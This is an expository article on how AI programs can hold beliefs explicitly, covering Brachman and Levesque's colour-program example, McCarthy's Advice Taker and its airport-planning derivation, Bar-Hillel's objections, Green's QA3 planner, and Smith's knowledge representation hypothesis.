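# The Knowledge Representation Hypothesis and Explicit Beliefs in Programs

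## What does it mean for a program to hold a belief explicitly?

In artificial intelligence, a program holds a belief explicitly when it stores a sentence that expresses the belief and uses that sentence to work out what to do. John McCarthy published a design for such a program, the Advice Taker, in 1959. In 1982 Brian Cantwell Smith named the assumption behind such programs the knowledge representation hypothesis. The terms used to discuss explicit beliefs come mostly from philosophy and logic.

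### Beliefs and propositions

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers count even mundane beliefs, such as that a coffee mug is on the desk, and a person can have a belief without thinking about it at the time. A person believes a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can also hope, fear or doubt that a proposition is true, and philosophers call all these states, including belief, propositional attitudes.

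Belief differs from the other attitudes mainly in its effects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Her belief explains the walk even if there is no beer. Knowledge is different, since nobody can know something false. AI researchers tend to overlook this distinction. In their 2004 textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Brachman and Levesque treat knowing, being certain and merely suspecting alike, because in each case somebody takes the world to be one way and not another. The "knowledge" in a program may therefore be wrong, so "belief" is the safer word for it.

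Belief ascription means saying that a system believes something, and people often do it to machines. Someone losing to a chess program might say that it moved as it did because it believed its queen was vulnerable. Brachman and Levesque contrast this with a description closer to the code, in which an evaluation procedure returned +7 after a search to depth 4. The second description may be more accurate, but it gives a player little help in choosing a reply. Such talk can also mislead, as when someone describes a thermostat as wanting to warm the room, though an electrical account of it leaves nothing out. And even when an ascription is useful, that doesn't settle whether anything inside the machine corresponds to the belief.

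### Two programs about colours

Brachman and Levesque show what such a thing inside the machine might be with a pair of tiny programs. Each takes the name of a thing and prints its colour. The originals are in PROLOG, a programming language that grew out of logic. In plainer notation, one of them, call it the instruction program, comes to this:

```
To answer a question about X, use the first line that fits:
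    X is snow       ->  print "It's white."
    X is grass      ->  print "It's green."
    X is sky        ->  print "It's yellow."
    anything else   ->  print "Beats me."
```

The other, the list program, has one general instruction and a list to go with it:

```
To answer a question about X:
    if the list yields color(X, Y), print "It's Y."
    otherwise print "Beats me."

The list:
    color(snow, white)
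    color(sky, yellow)
    color(vegetation, green)
    madeof(grass, vegetation)
    color(X, Y)  if  madeof(X, Z) and color(Z, Y)
```

Both programs print white for snow, green for grass and, wrongly, yellow for the sky. Both give up on mud.

The entry color(snow, white) is a declarative representation, which is a statement of how things are, kept separate from the procedures that use it. The instruction program has only a procedural representation, which is information built into instructions for doing something. No part of it states that snow is white. Its snow line comes closest, but Brachman and Levesque remark that if this line represents any belief at all, it is a belief about what ought to be printed.

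Both programs contain a line that causes the answer "white". Deleting color(snow, white) from the list program removes that answer, and so does deleting the snow line from the instruction program. The difference is that only the line in the list program also reads as a sentence about snow.

### From stored sentences to new ones

No entry on the list gives the colour of grass, so the list program has to derive it by logical inference.

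The standard language for this is predicate logic, also called first-order logic, which the philosopher Gottlob Frege invented to formalise mathematical inference. Its simplest sentences put a predicate, which stands for a property or a relation, in front of the names of the things it applies to. Dog(fido) means that Fido is a dog, and Color(snow, white) means that snow is white. Connectives build longer sentences out of short ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then". Quantifiers make general claims, with ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there is". "Every dog is a mammal" becomes

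∀x (Dog(x) → Mammal(x))

or, word for word, "for all x, if x is a dog then x is a mammal". The quantifier matters. Dog(x) on its own is neither true nor false, because x stands for nothing in particular, and so it expresses no proposition that anyone could believe.

Modus ponens is the rule that infers Q from the sentences P and "if P then Q". To apply it to Fido, put his name in place of x in the general sentence, which gives Dog(fido) → Mammal(fido). If the list also contains Dog(fido), modus ponens yields Mammal(fido). A machine can do this by checking that the symbols in a stored sentence match those before the arrow, then copying out those after it. Brachman and Levesque compare the process to binary addition. The rules for adding columns turn 1011 and 10 into 1101 by manipulating digits, and because the original digits stand for eleven and two, the result stands for thirteen.

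In their course slides, also called *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) use the same dog to show that Dog(fido) alone does not imply that Fido is a mammal, a point newcomers often miss. Logic attaches no fixed meaning to the symbol "Dog", so the fact that dogs are mammals, which any English speaker takes for granted, has to go into the list as a separate sentence.

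Grass takes one more substitution. The last entry on the colour list, in logical notation, is

∀x ∀y ∀z ((MadeOf(x, z) ∧ Color(z, y)) → Color(x, y))

which means that a thing has the colour of whatever it consists of. Put grass for x, vegetation for z and green for y. The list contains both MadeOf(grass, vegetation) and Color(vegetation, green), which together make up the part before the arrow, and modus ponens yields Color(grass, green). (PROLOG works backwards, starting from the question and hunting for entries that would settle it, but the logical step is the same.) As a claim about the world the rule is false, by the way. A painted door does not have the colour of its wood. That is no reason to deny that the rule expresses a belief.

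A list like this is a knowledge base, a collection of stored sentences that a reasoning procedure consults and extends. Reasoning lets the program reach conclusions that are not stored in the list. Brachman and Levesque imagine a medical system with two entries, one that a certain patient is allergic to a medication *m* and one that anyone allergic to *m* is also allergic to a medication *m′*. Neither entry alone shows that the patient is allergic to *m′*, so a system that could only retrieve its entries could not warn the doctor against prescribing it. A system that can also apply modus ponens can derive the allergy in one step.

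The colour programs show the same effect on a small scale. They behave almost identically, though Brachman and Levesque introduce them as identical. When the input is "vegetation", the instruction program prints "Beats me." and the list program prints "It's green." The list program has an entry about vegetation to help it answer questions about grass, and it can use the same entry to answer this question, which the instruction program has no line for.

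### Adding, correcting and reusing a fact

Suppose we want the programs to cover canaries. The instruction program needs a new line above "anything else", or the machine will never reach it. The list program needs the entry color(canary, yellow). Either change takes one line, so a program with a single job gains very little from the declarative version.

Keeping the colours in a list makes the program easier to extend and correct. If a programmer extends both programs to paint pictures, the instruction program needs a new set of instructions (white paint for snow, green for grass, and so on), so each colour is now stored in two places. When someone notices that the sky is not yellow, the programmer has to find and fix both. If they fix only the printing instruction, the program will print "blue" and paint yellow. In the list program, the printing and painting routines use the same list, so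 changing color(sky, yellow) to color(sky, blue) corrects both, along with any routine added later that uses the list.

The list program can handle some new uses with hardly any new code. To find all the white things, it can look for every X that fits color(X, white), and it gets snow. In the instruction program, the word "white" occurs only inside text to print, and nothing leads from a colour back to the things that have it. The list program's entries can also explain its answers. It answers "green" for grass because grass consists of vegetation and vegetation is green. Brachman and Levesque defend this use of "because" on the grounds that removing either entry changes the answer.

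Looking things up and reasoning about them takes time, and Brachman and Levesque grant that a program would run faster if its designer were to "compile out" the knowledge base, distributing each fact to the procedures that need it. Doing this to the list program would produce the instruction program. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought human experts resembled the instruction program. He argued that a chess novice has to figure out the position, while a master simply sees what to do. His view is easiest to defend for skills such as riding a bicycle. Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see how know-how could be a kind of belief unless people have a myriad of beliefs about tiny details of procedure.

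Brachman and Levesque reply that they suspect compiling out works as long as the designer knows all the tasks in advance. For a quiz on three words, the instruction program is the better design. But someone who reads for the first time that about half the population of Peru lives in the Andes cannot build this fact into the activities that will one day need it, because nobody knows which those are, so it has to stay available as a fact.

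Brachman and Levesque tie this to what the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called cognitive penetrability, the dependence of an action on what the agent believes. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, but not if they believe that someone is testing it, whether they learned this from a notice or a colleague. By contrast, a person blinks at an approaching object even when quite sure that it will stop short of the eye. In Brachman and Levesque's view, a knowledge-based system is distinguished by being designed to work more like the response to the alarm, so that its behaviour adjusts when someone tells it a fact.

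### Is a stored sentence sufficient, and is it necessary?

This leaves open whether the list program believes anything in the sense that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge.

One question is whether a stored sentence is sufficient for a belief, for example whether the list program believes that snow is white because it stores color(snow, white) and uses it. Storage alone is surely not enough. A programmer could type "snow is white" into the instruction program as a comment, which the machine skips, and no one would credit the program with a new belief. Representationalists, who hold that believing something involves having an inner representation of it, also require that the representation be ready for use in inferences and in choosing means to ends. The list program meets part of this requirement because it draws inferences. But it has no ends of its own and has never seen snow,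 and the entry's only effect is a few printed words. The hard part is deciding how much of a belief's normal role a sentence must play before it counts as one.

Another question is whether a stored sentence is necessary for belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were so, and that inner arrangements matter only because they produce these dispositions. On their view, lacking an entry about snow does not by itself disqualify the instruction program. If anything disqualifies it, it is how little the program can do, and a system with much richer behaviour and no more stored sentences might pass. An intermediate position is that belief needs an inner representation, but not necessarily a sentence. Some philosophers have proposed that the representation is more like a map. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything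 else at once, whereas in a list of sentences each of those distances would take a separate inference to update.

Whether a sentence in the right role is enough for belief is a separate question from whether belief requires sentences at all. Someone may think such a sentence is enough and still allow that a dog, with no sentences in its head, believes there is food in the bowl. Someone else may think that belief requires sentences but also requires perception or aims.

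Engineers care about the answers because they want to know whether a system without separate sentences can still let them correct a fact in one place and reuse it anywhere, as the list program does. Philosophers care because they have long asked how a purely physical thing could have beliefs, and a program is a physical thing whose workings they can inspect line by line. People who study language models care because deception depends on what the deceiver believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that evaluators who test for deception therefore already presuppose beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is difficult at best to establish what a model believes, and that for current models the question may have no determinate answer.

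## How was McCarthy's Advice Taker supposed to work?

The list program draws inferences about colours but uses them only to print words. The Advice Taker was a design for a program that would act on its inferences. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed giving it sentences about its surroundings and about what somebody wanted from it, and letting it deduce what to do next.

McCarthy presented the paper at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes at Teddington, England, in November 1958. People usually cite it under 1959, when the proceedings came out. *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report that McCarthy and Marvin Minsky wrote at MIT soon after the symposium, gives the dates as 24 to 27 November 1958. Later retypings of the paper have the wrong date, with December 1959 in McCarthy's 1986 copy and December 1958 in his 1987 copy. Minsky was McCarthy's colleague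 at MIT, and the two planned to design the program together.

Programs that manipulated logical formulas already existed. The Logic Theory Machine of Newell, Simon and Shaw proved theorems of logic, and Gelernter's program proved theorems of geometry. In both, logic was the subject matter, while the heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a proof) were part of the code. McCarthy wanted to write the heuristics as sentences too, so that a person could improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things.

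### Telling instead of programming

McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position and avoid a line of play that had lost before, but Samuel had provided for both kinds of change in advance. McCarthy thought no existing scheme could discover anything as abstract as the principle of the opposition, which concerns when one player can force the other to give ground.

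There was one known way to make a machine that could learn any behaviour, which was to have it generate behaviours and try them out. A designer could encode the behaviours as nerve nets (an early name for artificial neural networks), Turing machines or ordinary computer programs. McCarthy had two complaints about these encodings. Interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones. More important, in his view, a small and interesting change of behaviour has no simple representation in them. Telling a driver that a bridge is closed, for example, changes the driver's behaviour in one easily stated way. In a nerve net, the same change might require adjusting a great many connections, and nothing about the bridge indicates which ones. McCarthy compared this to encoding an animal as a set of blueprints, where a random alteration would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to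 meet. Genes do better, and he admitted that he found it hard to see how.

The complaint about rarity counts against blind trial and error, but much less against modern training methods, which calculate how to change each connection to reduce the error. The complaint about small changes doesn't depend on how a net got its connections, so it remains an empirical question whether anyone can change one fact in a trained network and leave the rest alone.

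McCarthy based the Advice Taker on the principle that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. He reasoned that a machine able to discover an abstraction must be able to represent it in some fairly simple way, so a person should be able to supply the abstraction directly. The principle looks doubtful for skills such as riding a bicycle, but McCarthy had abstractions in mind, and language was the only way he knew to express them.

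People instruct machines mostly with imperative sentences, which are commands. They instruct each other mostly with declarative sentences about the situation, plus a few commands to express what they want. McCarthy granted that imperatives run faster, because the procedure is already laid out, and that they assume no previous knowledge on the machine's part. He listed four advantages of declaratives:

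1. They can draw on what the machine already knows.
2. They have logical consequences, and a designer can arrange for the machine to have the simpler ones available.
3. Their meaning depends much less on their order, which makes it easier to add an afterthought, such as the canary entry in the list program.
4. Their effect depends less on the previous state of the system, so the instructor needs to know less about that state.

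McCarthy's definition of common sense relies on declarative sentences having consequences. He wrote that a program has common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide ..." of what it already knows and anything people tell it. The program doesn't have to know much or be right. Whether it meets the definition depends almost entirely on what counts as "sufficiently wide", which McCarthy left vague.

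### Lists, deductions and orders

The Advice Taker stores expressions. An expression is either a term or a sequence of expressions, so expressions can be nested to any depth. The computer represents each one as a list structure, a list whose items may themselves be lists. The system treats some expressions as declarative sentences, while others stand for individuals, functions or programs.

A procedure called the immediate deduction routine takes a list of premises and, at least in its initial version, writes down everything that follows from them in one step. McCarthy expected it to need only one rule, combining modus ponens with substitution for variables. Given Dog(fido) and the general sentence about dogs and mammals, such a rule produces Mammal(fido) without storing the special case Dog(fido) → Mammal(fido). McCarthy wanted to avoid overloading the machine with such special cases.

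The Advice Taker also has a property list for each object, which holds the specific things recorded about it. McCarthy used "object" for anything about which there is something to record beyond what follows from the form of its name. The number 1776 is an object to most Americans, because they remember it as the year the American Revolution started. (The fighting began the year before, so this is a belief rather than knowledge.) Most people know nothing about 3812 beyond what they can work out from its digits, so it is not an object to them. The property list may also hold a conclusion that the system could deduce again, but only with difficulty.

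The program repeatedly applies the deduction routine to a list of premises and obeys the conclusions that are imperative sentences. These can make it print a sentence, move sentences between lists, or run the routine that deduces and obeys again. One deduction can therefore determine what the program reasons about next.

### The route to the airport

McCarthy's example is a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. His car is at home too, so he should walk to the car and drive. These are the premises, in McCarthy's notation and in his five groups, except that the rules for walking and driving have other letters as variables:

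```
Where things are
    at(I, desk)
    at(desk, home)
    at(car, home)
    at(home, county)
    at(airport, county)
    at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)

When walking and driving are possible
    walkable(p), at(q, p), at(r, p), at(I, q)
        → can(go(q, r, walking))
    drivable(p), at(q, p), at(r, p), at(car, q), at(I, car)
        → can(go(q, r, driving))
    walkable(home)
    drivable(county)

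What going achieves
    did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y)

The goal
    want(at(I, airport))

Rules for almost any problem of this sort
    (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z)
    canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v)
        → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v)
    x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)
```

A comma before an arrow means "and". McCarthy's own numbering goes up to sixteen because he also gives a two-sentence version of the rule that "at" is transitive. The walking rule means that if a place p is walkable, and q and r are both in it, then someone at q can walk to r. The driving rule is similar but also requires the car to be at the starting point and the traveller to be at the car.

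"Canachult" is short for "can achieve ultimately". The formula canachult(x, y, z) means that in a situation where x holds, one can perform the action y, and doing so ultimately brings about a situation where z holds. The expression prog(y, u) stands for the program of doing y and then u. In these general rules, some of the letters stand for whole sentences, such as at(I, desk), which ordinary first-order logic does not allow because its variables stand only for things.

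From the premises the Advice Taker has to deduce the following, in more or less this order:

```
1. at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking))
       If he is at the desk, he can walk to the car.
2. at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving))
       If he is at the car, he can drive from home to the airport.
3. did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, car)
       Once he has walked there, he is at the car.
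4. did(go(home, airport, driving)) → at(I, airport)
       Once he has driven there, he is at the airport.
5. canachult(at(I, desk), go(desk, car, walking), at(I, car))
       Walking will get him from the desk to the car.
6. canachult(at(I, car), go(home, airport, driving), at(I, airport))
       Driving will get him from the car to the airport.
7. canachult(at(I, desk),
             prog(go(desk, car, walking), go(home, airport, driving)),
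             at(I, airport))
       Walking and then driving will get him from the desk to the airport.
8. do(go(desk, car, walking))
       Walk from the desk to the car.
```

Line 1 comes from the walking rule by substituting home for p, desk for q and car for r. The premises contain walkable(home), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), so the only condition left before the arrow is at(I, desk). Line 2 comes from the driving rule in the same way, with the county as the drivable place. Lines 3 and 4 apply the rule that someone who has gone to a place is at that place.

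Line 5 combines the possibility of walking to the car with the result of doing so, and line 6 does the same for the drive. The walk ends at the car, where the drive has to begin, so line 7 can join them into one plan that leads from the desk to the airport. The last general rule then applies because the traveller is at the desk, the plan leads from there to the airport, and he wants to be at the airport. The program uses this rule to deduce an order to carry out the plan's first step, and then acts on that order.

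Without at(car, home) among its premises, the Advice Taker could not derive lines 1 and 2, so it would not produce the order to walk to the car. Like color(snow, white) in the list program, the entry reads as a statement about the world and also affects what happens. In the Advice Taker, the effect is an action that serves a goal, although the goal is just another sentence that somebody has put in.

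The example is not quite complete, because line 8 orders only the walk. Presumably the program would run through the cycle again at the car, but by then the plan would consist only of the drive, and the last rule applies only to plans with two parts. McCarthy noted that the system would have to treat a single action as a one-step program, but left the details open.

### Choosing the premises

Applying the Advice Taker's deduction routine to everything the program knows would take too long, so other procedures first choose a short list of premises. The deduction is easy once the right premises are on the list. McCarthy therefore said that the program's intelligence, "if any", would lie in the procedures that choose the premises rather than in the deduction routine.

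McCarthy insisted that nearly all the premises be in memory before the problem comes up. The exceptions are the goal and at(I, desk), which the program gets from a routine that answers the question "where am I". Any machine as good as a person at finding its way around could reasonably be expected to have the other premises. If a programmer had to add sentences written just for this trip, the program would not be showing common sense.

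To collect the premises, the program starts with only want(at(I, airport)) on a "main list". An observation routine records that the list's only sentence expresses a want. From this record and a short list of standing orders, the program deduces that it should copy sentences from certain property lists, starting with the most specific heading. It finds nothing under want(at(I, airport)) unless the same problem has arisen before. The next heading, want(at(I, x)), covers wanting to get anywhere. It contains the rules for walking and driving, the rule about the result of going somewhere, the transitivity of "at", and an order to find out where the traveller is. The last heading, want(x), covers wanting anything and contains the three general rules about achieving goals.

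The program still needs the facts about the desk, the car and the county. It finds them by searching for a place that contains both the traveller and the airport, working upwards through the property lists from the desk to the home to the county. This leads to the driving rule, which requires the traveller to be at the car. Getting to the car is a smaller problem of the same kind, so the program repeats the search inside the home and finds the walking rule. It collects the remaining "at" sentences as it searches.

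In this scheme, the program obeys many of the more abstract sentences without reasoning about them, much as a stimulus triggers a response. McCarthy conjectured that the boundary between unconscious and conscious thought in people might also fall between heuristics they merely obey and sentences they use as premises.

McCarthy only sketched this design. He had not worked out the standing orders, he wrote the observations in English because he had no notation for them, and he promised to formalise the heuristics in another paper.

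### Bar-Hillel's objections

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the sharpest response at the symposium. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he said McCarthy's paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed.

He first objected that if "at" means something like being in the immediate neighbourhood of a thing, it cannot be transitive, because everything would then be in the neighbourhood of everything. McCarthy replied that he had not tried to capture the English word. He used "at" as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a sub-place, which is transitive. The reply is good enough, and the objection matters little anyway, because none of the eight lines uses the transitivity rule. Only the search for premises uses it, to place the traveller in the county.

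Bar-Hillel also found it incredible that "Walk from your desk to your car!" could follow from such premises by sound deduction. A taxi might be cheaper, or one might cancel the flight. McCarthy answered that he intended the logic to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises. He is right that the order follows, but the rule that produces it is weak because it lets the program deduce an order to take the first step of any plan that reaches the goal, even a silly one. With a few added sentences about taxis, the program could also deduce an order to call one. Even the existing premises yield an order to walk from the desk to the desk, because a plan that begins with that step still ends at the airport.

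The example leaves out time. The right action depends on when the traveller is at his desk, when he has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes. McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he maintained that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the simple one, and that solving them would make it easy to add the complexity. The premises give some reason to doubt this. None of the "at" sentences includes a time, so at(car, home) would still be on the list after the car had reached the airport.

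Bar-Hillel said the decisive question was how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needs as premises. He did not believe any program could separate the facts relevant to a given problem from all the others in the universe. McCarthy did not address this, but he answered a related complaint, that it was trivial to assume the premises were in memory. He explained that he wanted to rule out ready-made sentences such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". With *n* known places in the county there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such sentences, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and people plainly do not remember each one. One driving rule and a hundred "at" sentences can replace them all. This shows why general rules are useful, but it does not explain how a program would find the right ones.

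Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine pattern recognition, thought Bar-Hillel had applied the wrong standard. In his view, the important question was whether McCarthy could change the program until it worked, and logical consistency had nothing to do with that. When Bar-Hillel pressed him, Selfridge replied, "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him."

### From LISP to a working planner

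The project's most lasting product was the programming language LISP. McCarthy explained in *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I* that his group had designed it for experiments with the Advice Taker, which needed to manipulate expressions representing declarative and imperative sentences. McCarthy and Minsky reported that Minsky and S. R. Russell had begun to program a version of the Advice Taker, starting with routines for goals that break down into subgoals. In a later report, McCarthy and Minsky still described LISP as the language in which they would write it. Nobody seems to have finished that version.

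Others took up the idea, including Fischer Black, who is better known for the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. Black wrote a question-answering program for his 1964 Harvard doctorate. According to a survey excerpted by HOPL, an online history of programming languages, the program could solve all of McCarthy's Advice Taker problems. Its deductive system was equivalent only to the propositional calculus, which has connectives but no quantifiers.

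Cordell Green's program QA3, written in LISP at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, used full first-order logic. Green remarked in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* that one might call such a system an advice taker. QA3 treats its facts as axioms and answers a question by trying to prove it as a theorem. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy (2000) credits Green with the first paper to use a theorem prover for planning.

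Green dealt with change by adding the state of the world to each sentence. In one of his examples a robot starts at point *a* and has to reach point *c*:

```
AT(a, s0)
AT(a, s) → AT(b, move(a, b, s))
AT(b, s) → AT(c, move(b, c, s))

Question: is there a state s in which AT(c, s)?
Answer:   yes, s = move(b, c, move(a, b, s0))
```

Here s0 is the initial state, and move(a, b, s) is the state that results from moving from *a* to *b* in state *s*. QA3 assumes that the robot is not at *c* in any state. It follows that the robot is never at *b*, and hence never at *a*, which contradicts the first axiom. While deriving the contradiction, the program records what *s* would have to be, and this record is the plan. Read from the inside outwards, the plan is to move from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*.

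QA3 also provides some evidence for McCarthy's view of declarative sentences. An earlier program, Bertram Raphael's SIR, used a separate subroutine for each type of question, and adding a new relation usually meant changes throughout the system. Green reports that entering all of SIR's facts into QA3 as axioms took two hours at a teletype, and that QA3 could then answer essentially all the questions SIR had answered. Green chose his test questions largely from earlier programs, so the comparison does not show how well the method would work on practical problems.

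These programs help us judge which of Bar-Hillel's objections have lasted. He was right that time could not be left out, though later work showed how to include it. McCarthy developed a theory of situations for the Advice Taker in 1963, and Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, showed how to state that an action takes a given number of seconds. McCarthy was wrong to expect that adding such things would be easy. Once every sentence refers to a state, a fact about one state no longer carries over to the next. In an example with two players, Green needed a special axiom that when one moves, the other stays put. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, listed as a major disadvantage of the approach that a program has to re-establish every unchanged and irrelevant property of the world after each action. The difficulty of stating what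 an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone became known as the frame problem.

The objection about relevance has held up best, at least against programs that reason from stored sentences. QA3 kept a small working list separate from its full set of axioms. At first the list contained only the denial of the question, and an axiom was added when its symbols matched something already there in a way that allowed an inference. This worked for small problems, and QA3 typically had room for a few hundred new sentences during a proof. But matching symbols is a weak test of relevance when there are millions of facts, as there would be in Cyc, the later project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Green thought that harder problems might need subject-specific advice about how to search, which QA3 could not take. McCarthy had wanted to supply such advice as sentences.

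In a 1979 paper, McCarthy accepted that one can often describe a system as knowing facts that it does not store as sentences. By 2000 he himself held that logical AI had not worked out what knowledge an agent needs or how to use it. He wrote that most formal systems work only because a person decides beforehand which phenomena to take into account, and that a machine with human-level ability would have to decide this for itself. His example was an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner expects the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but the student could also offer the janitor the barometer in exchange for the answer. Bar-Hillel had raised the same difficulty in 1958 with his taxi example.

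Bar-Hillel's stronger claim, that no program could ever tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, has held up less well. People don't sort through all the facts in the universe either, and a program only needs to find the useful ones most of the time. A current language model asked how to get to the airport is likely to mention taxis, traffic and check-in times. But it doesn't produce that answer by selecting sentences from a knowledge base and deducing an order from them.

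## What does Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis claim?

By the early 1980s, most AI researchers assumed that an intelligent program would resemble the Advice Taker in containing sentences that express what it knows and that affect what it does. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, his doctoral dissertation at MIT, named this assumption the knowledge representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, any intelligent process in a mechanical system has parts that satisfy two clauses:

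- (a) They are parts that "we as external observers naturally take to represent a propositional account of the knowledge" we see in the whole process.
- (b) Whatever we take them to mean, they "play a formal but causal and essential role in engendering the behaviour" that makes us credit the process with that knowledge.

Smith's example is a process that knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded. People might say this because of its answers about where dinosaurs probably lived, or its reaction to theories of how they died out. If the hypothesis is right, the best explanation of how the process works will mention a part that we understand as representing the fact that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. That part will also have helped produce the answers, and would have done so even if nobody had understood it that way.

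Clause (b) excludes parts that we can read but that do nothing, such as a comment in a program, and clause (a) excludes working parts that express nothing.

Smith also gave a looser formulation, which Rapaport (2004) includes alongside the exact one in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. The looser version covers beliefs as well as knowledge, so it includes the list program's mistaken belief about the sky. It describes the parts as "of a roughly linguistic sort" and adds an internal process that operates on them and responds only to their shape.

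### Programs that reason about their own reasoning

Smith's main subject was reflection, a program's ability to reason about its own reasoning. His interest began in 1976 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, when he tried to describe KRL, a knowledge representation language, in KRL itself. For the dissertation he built 3-LISP, a dialect of LISP in which a running program can obtain a description of the state of its own interpreter (the procedure that carries out its instructions), change that state and continue running.

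AI researchers wanted reflection because their programs used knowledge rigidly. A program that repairs circuits might do better if it could reason about which of its methods suited the fault. The usual proposal was to give the program representations of its own operations, just as it already had representations of circuits. Smith saw that this proposal assumed the knowledge representation hypothesis, so he stated the hypothesis in his prologue. He listed the Advice Taker among the clearest examples of the approach. The Advice Taker fits because McCarthy's observation routine was supposed to record facts about the program's own list of premises.

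Smith also explained how researchers had come to rely on stored representations. General-purpose theorem provers tended to explore possible inferences without direction. Programmers responded by writing procedures for particular tasks, which worked but could not be used for other tasks. Storing general descriptions and writing procedures to work on them seemed to combine the strengths of both approaches.

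The hypothesis does not require the procedures to use deduction. McDermott (1987), who had argued for basing AI on logic, came to reject the idea that much reasoning is deductive or nearly so. He still thought almost everyone in the field would accept that programs need a lot of knowledge. Somebody could agree with him on both points and still hold that programs store this knowledge as sentences.

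### How a part can work by its form alone

A LISP interpreter returns 5 when given the expression (+ 2 3). It does this by following rules about symbols, without understanding that the numeral 2 stands for a number. For this reason, Smith thought it almost a joke that programmers call it an interpreter.

Smith, in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, a short paper from the same period, distinguished what an expression stands for, which he wrote as Φ, from what the machine does with it, which he wrote as Ψ. (The letters are for philosophy and psychology.)

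| Expression | Φ: what it stands for | Ψ: what the machine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| (+ 2 3) | the number five | returns the numeral 5 |
| color(snow, white) | snow's being white | prints "It's white." when someone asks about snow |

Clause (a) is about Φ, and clause (b) is about Ψ. "Formal" in clause (b) means that we can describe everything the machine does with its expressions without mentioning what they stand for.

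Designers arrange for a process that doesn't use the meaning of its symbols to behave as if it understood them. In logic, they choose rules that derive a sentence from others only if it is true in every possible situation in which the others are all true. Modus ponens is such a rule, so a machine that applies it just by matching symbols never gets from true sentences to a false one.

### Does a belief depend on who reads it?

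The phrase "we as external observers" suggests that the contents of a program's beliefs might depend on its readers. Someone might use "snow" for coal and "white" for black, but otherwise speak ordinary English. To this person, color(snow, white) means that coal is black. They can type "snow", get "It's white." and be satisfied with the answer. The program works the same way for them as for anyone else, so nothing it does favours the usual reading over theirs. Smith made the general point that Ψ does not uniquely determine Φ.

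Smith accepted that, at least so far, people give computers their meanings. If his home computer told him that a friend's farm was on the west coast of Scotland, he wrote, the computer would not really have referred to Scotland, because it did not know what Scotland was. He would have supplied the connection himself. People can refer to things without anyone interpreting them, an ability he called semantic originality. He left open whether talk of meaning in computers was a convenient truth or a convenient fiction.

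In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst argues that if a system computes only when its states represent something, and representation depends on an observer, then whether the system computes also depends on an observer. He concludes that an objective account of computation cannot rely on representation. On such an account, it could still be an objective fact that a certain entry caused a certain answer, even if the entry's meaning depended on us.

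The hypothesis leaves open whether observers give a part its meaning by reading it or only recognise a meaning it already has. The second interpretation fits Smith's wording better, because he applied the hypothesis to people too. He wrote that, on this view, his own mind must contain a structure representing the fact that the sun sets each evening, and he plainly did not think he needed an observer to believe that fact.

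### What counts as a natural reading

The word "naturally" has to exclude far-fetched readings, such as an invented code in which the pebbles on a beach mean that snow is white. Tonneau, reviewing a 2007 book on representation by the philosopher William Ramsey, warns that one could trivially describe anything this way with sufficiently lax language.

A natural reading need not be obvious at first sight. Suppose a programmer replaces every name in the list program with an arbitrary code, so that color(snow, white) becomes r4(k17, k52), and translates the questions and answers to match. The program works as before, but nobody would recognise the entry at a glance. A better standard, which the coded list still meets, is that one consistent scheme for reading the symbols should make sense of all the entries and of the inferences the program draws from them.

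The instruction program is hard to exclude, because its lines for snow, grass and sky can each be read as stating that thing's colour. But this reading adds nothing to the explanation, since treating the snow line as an order to print certain words already accounts for everything it does. By contrast, color(vegetation, green) helps to answer questions about both vegetation and grass, and the simplest account of this is that the entry gives the colour of vegetation. The advantage is slight for color(snow, white), which has only one use in the program as it stands. How natural a reading is therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

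Another problem is that the word "propositional" fits sentences of logic, but many programs of the time stored networks instead, with a node for each object or category and labelled links between them. A link labelled "made of" from grass to vegetation is easy to read as a sentence, but the node for grass is not, because grass is neither true nor false.

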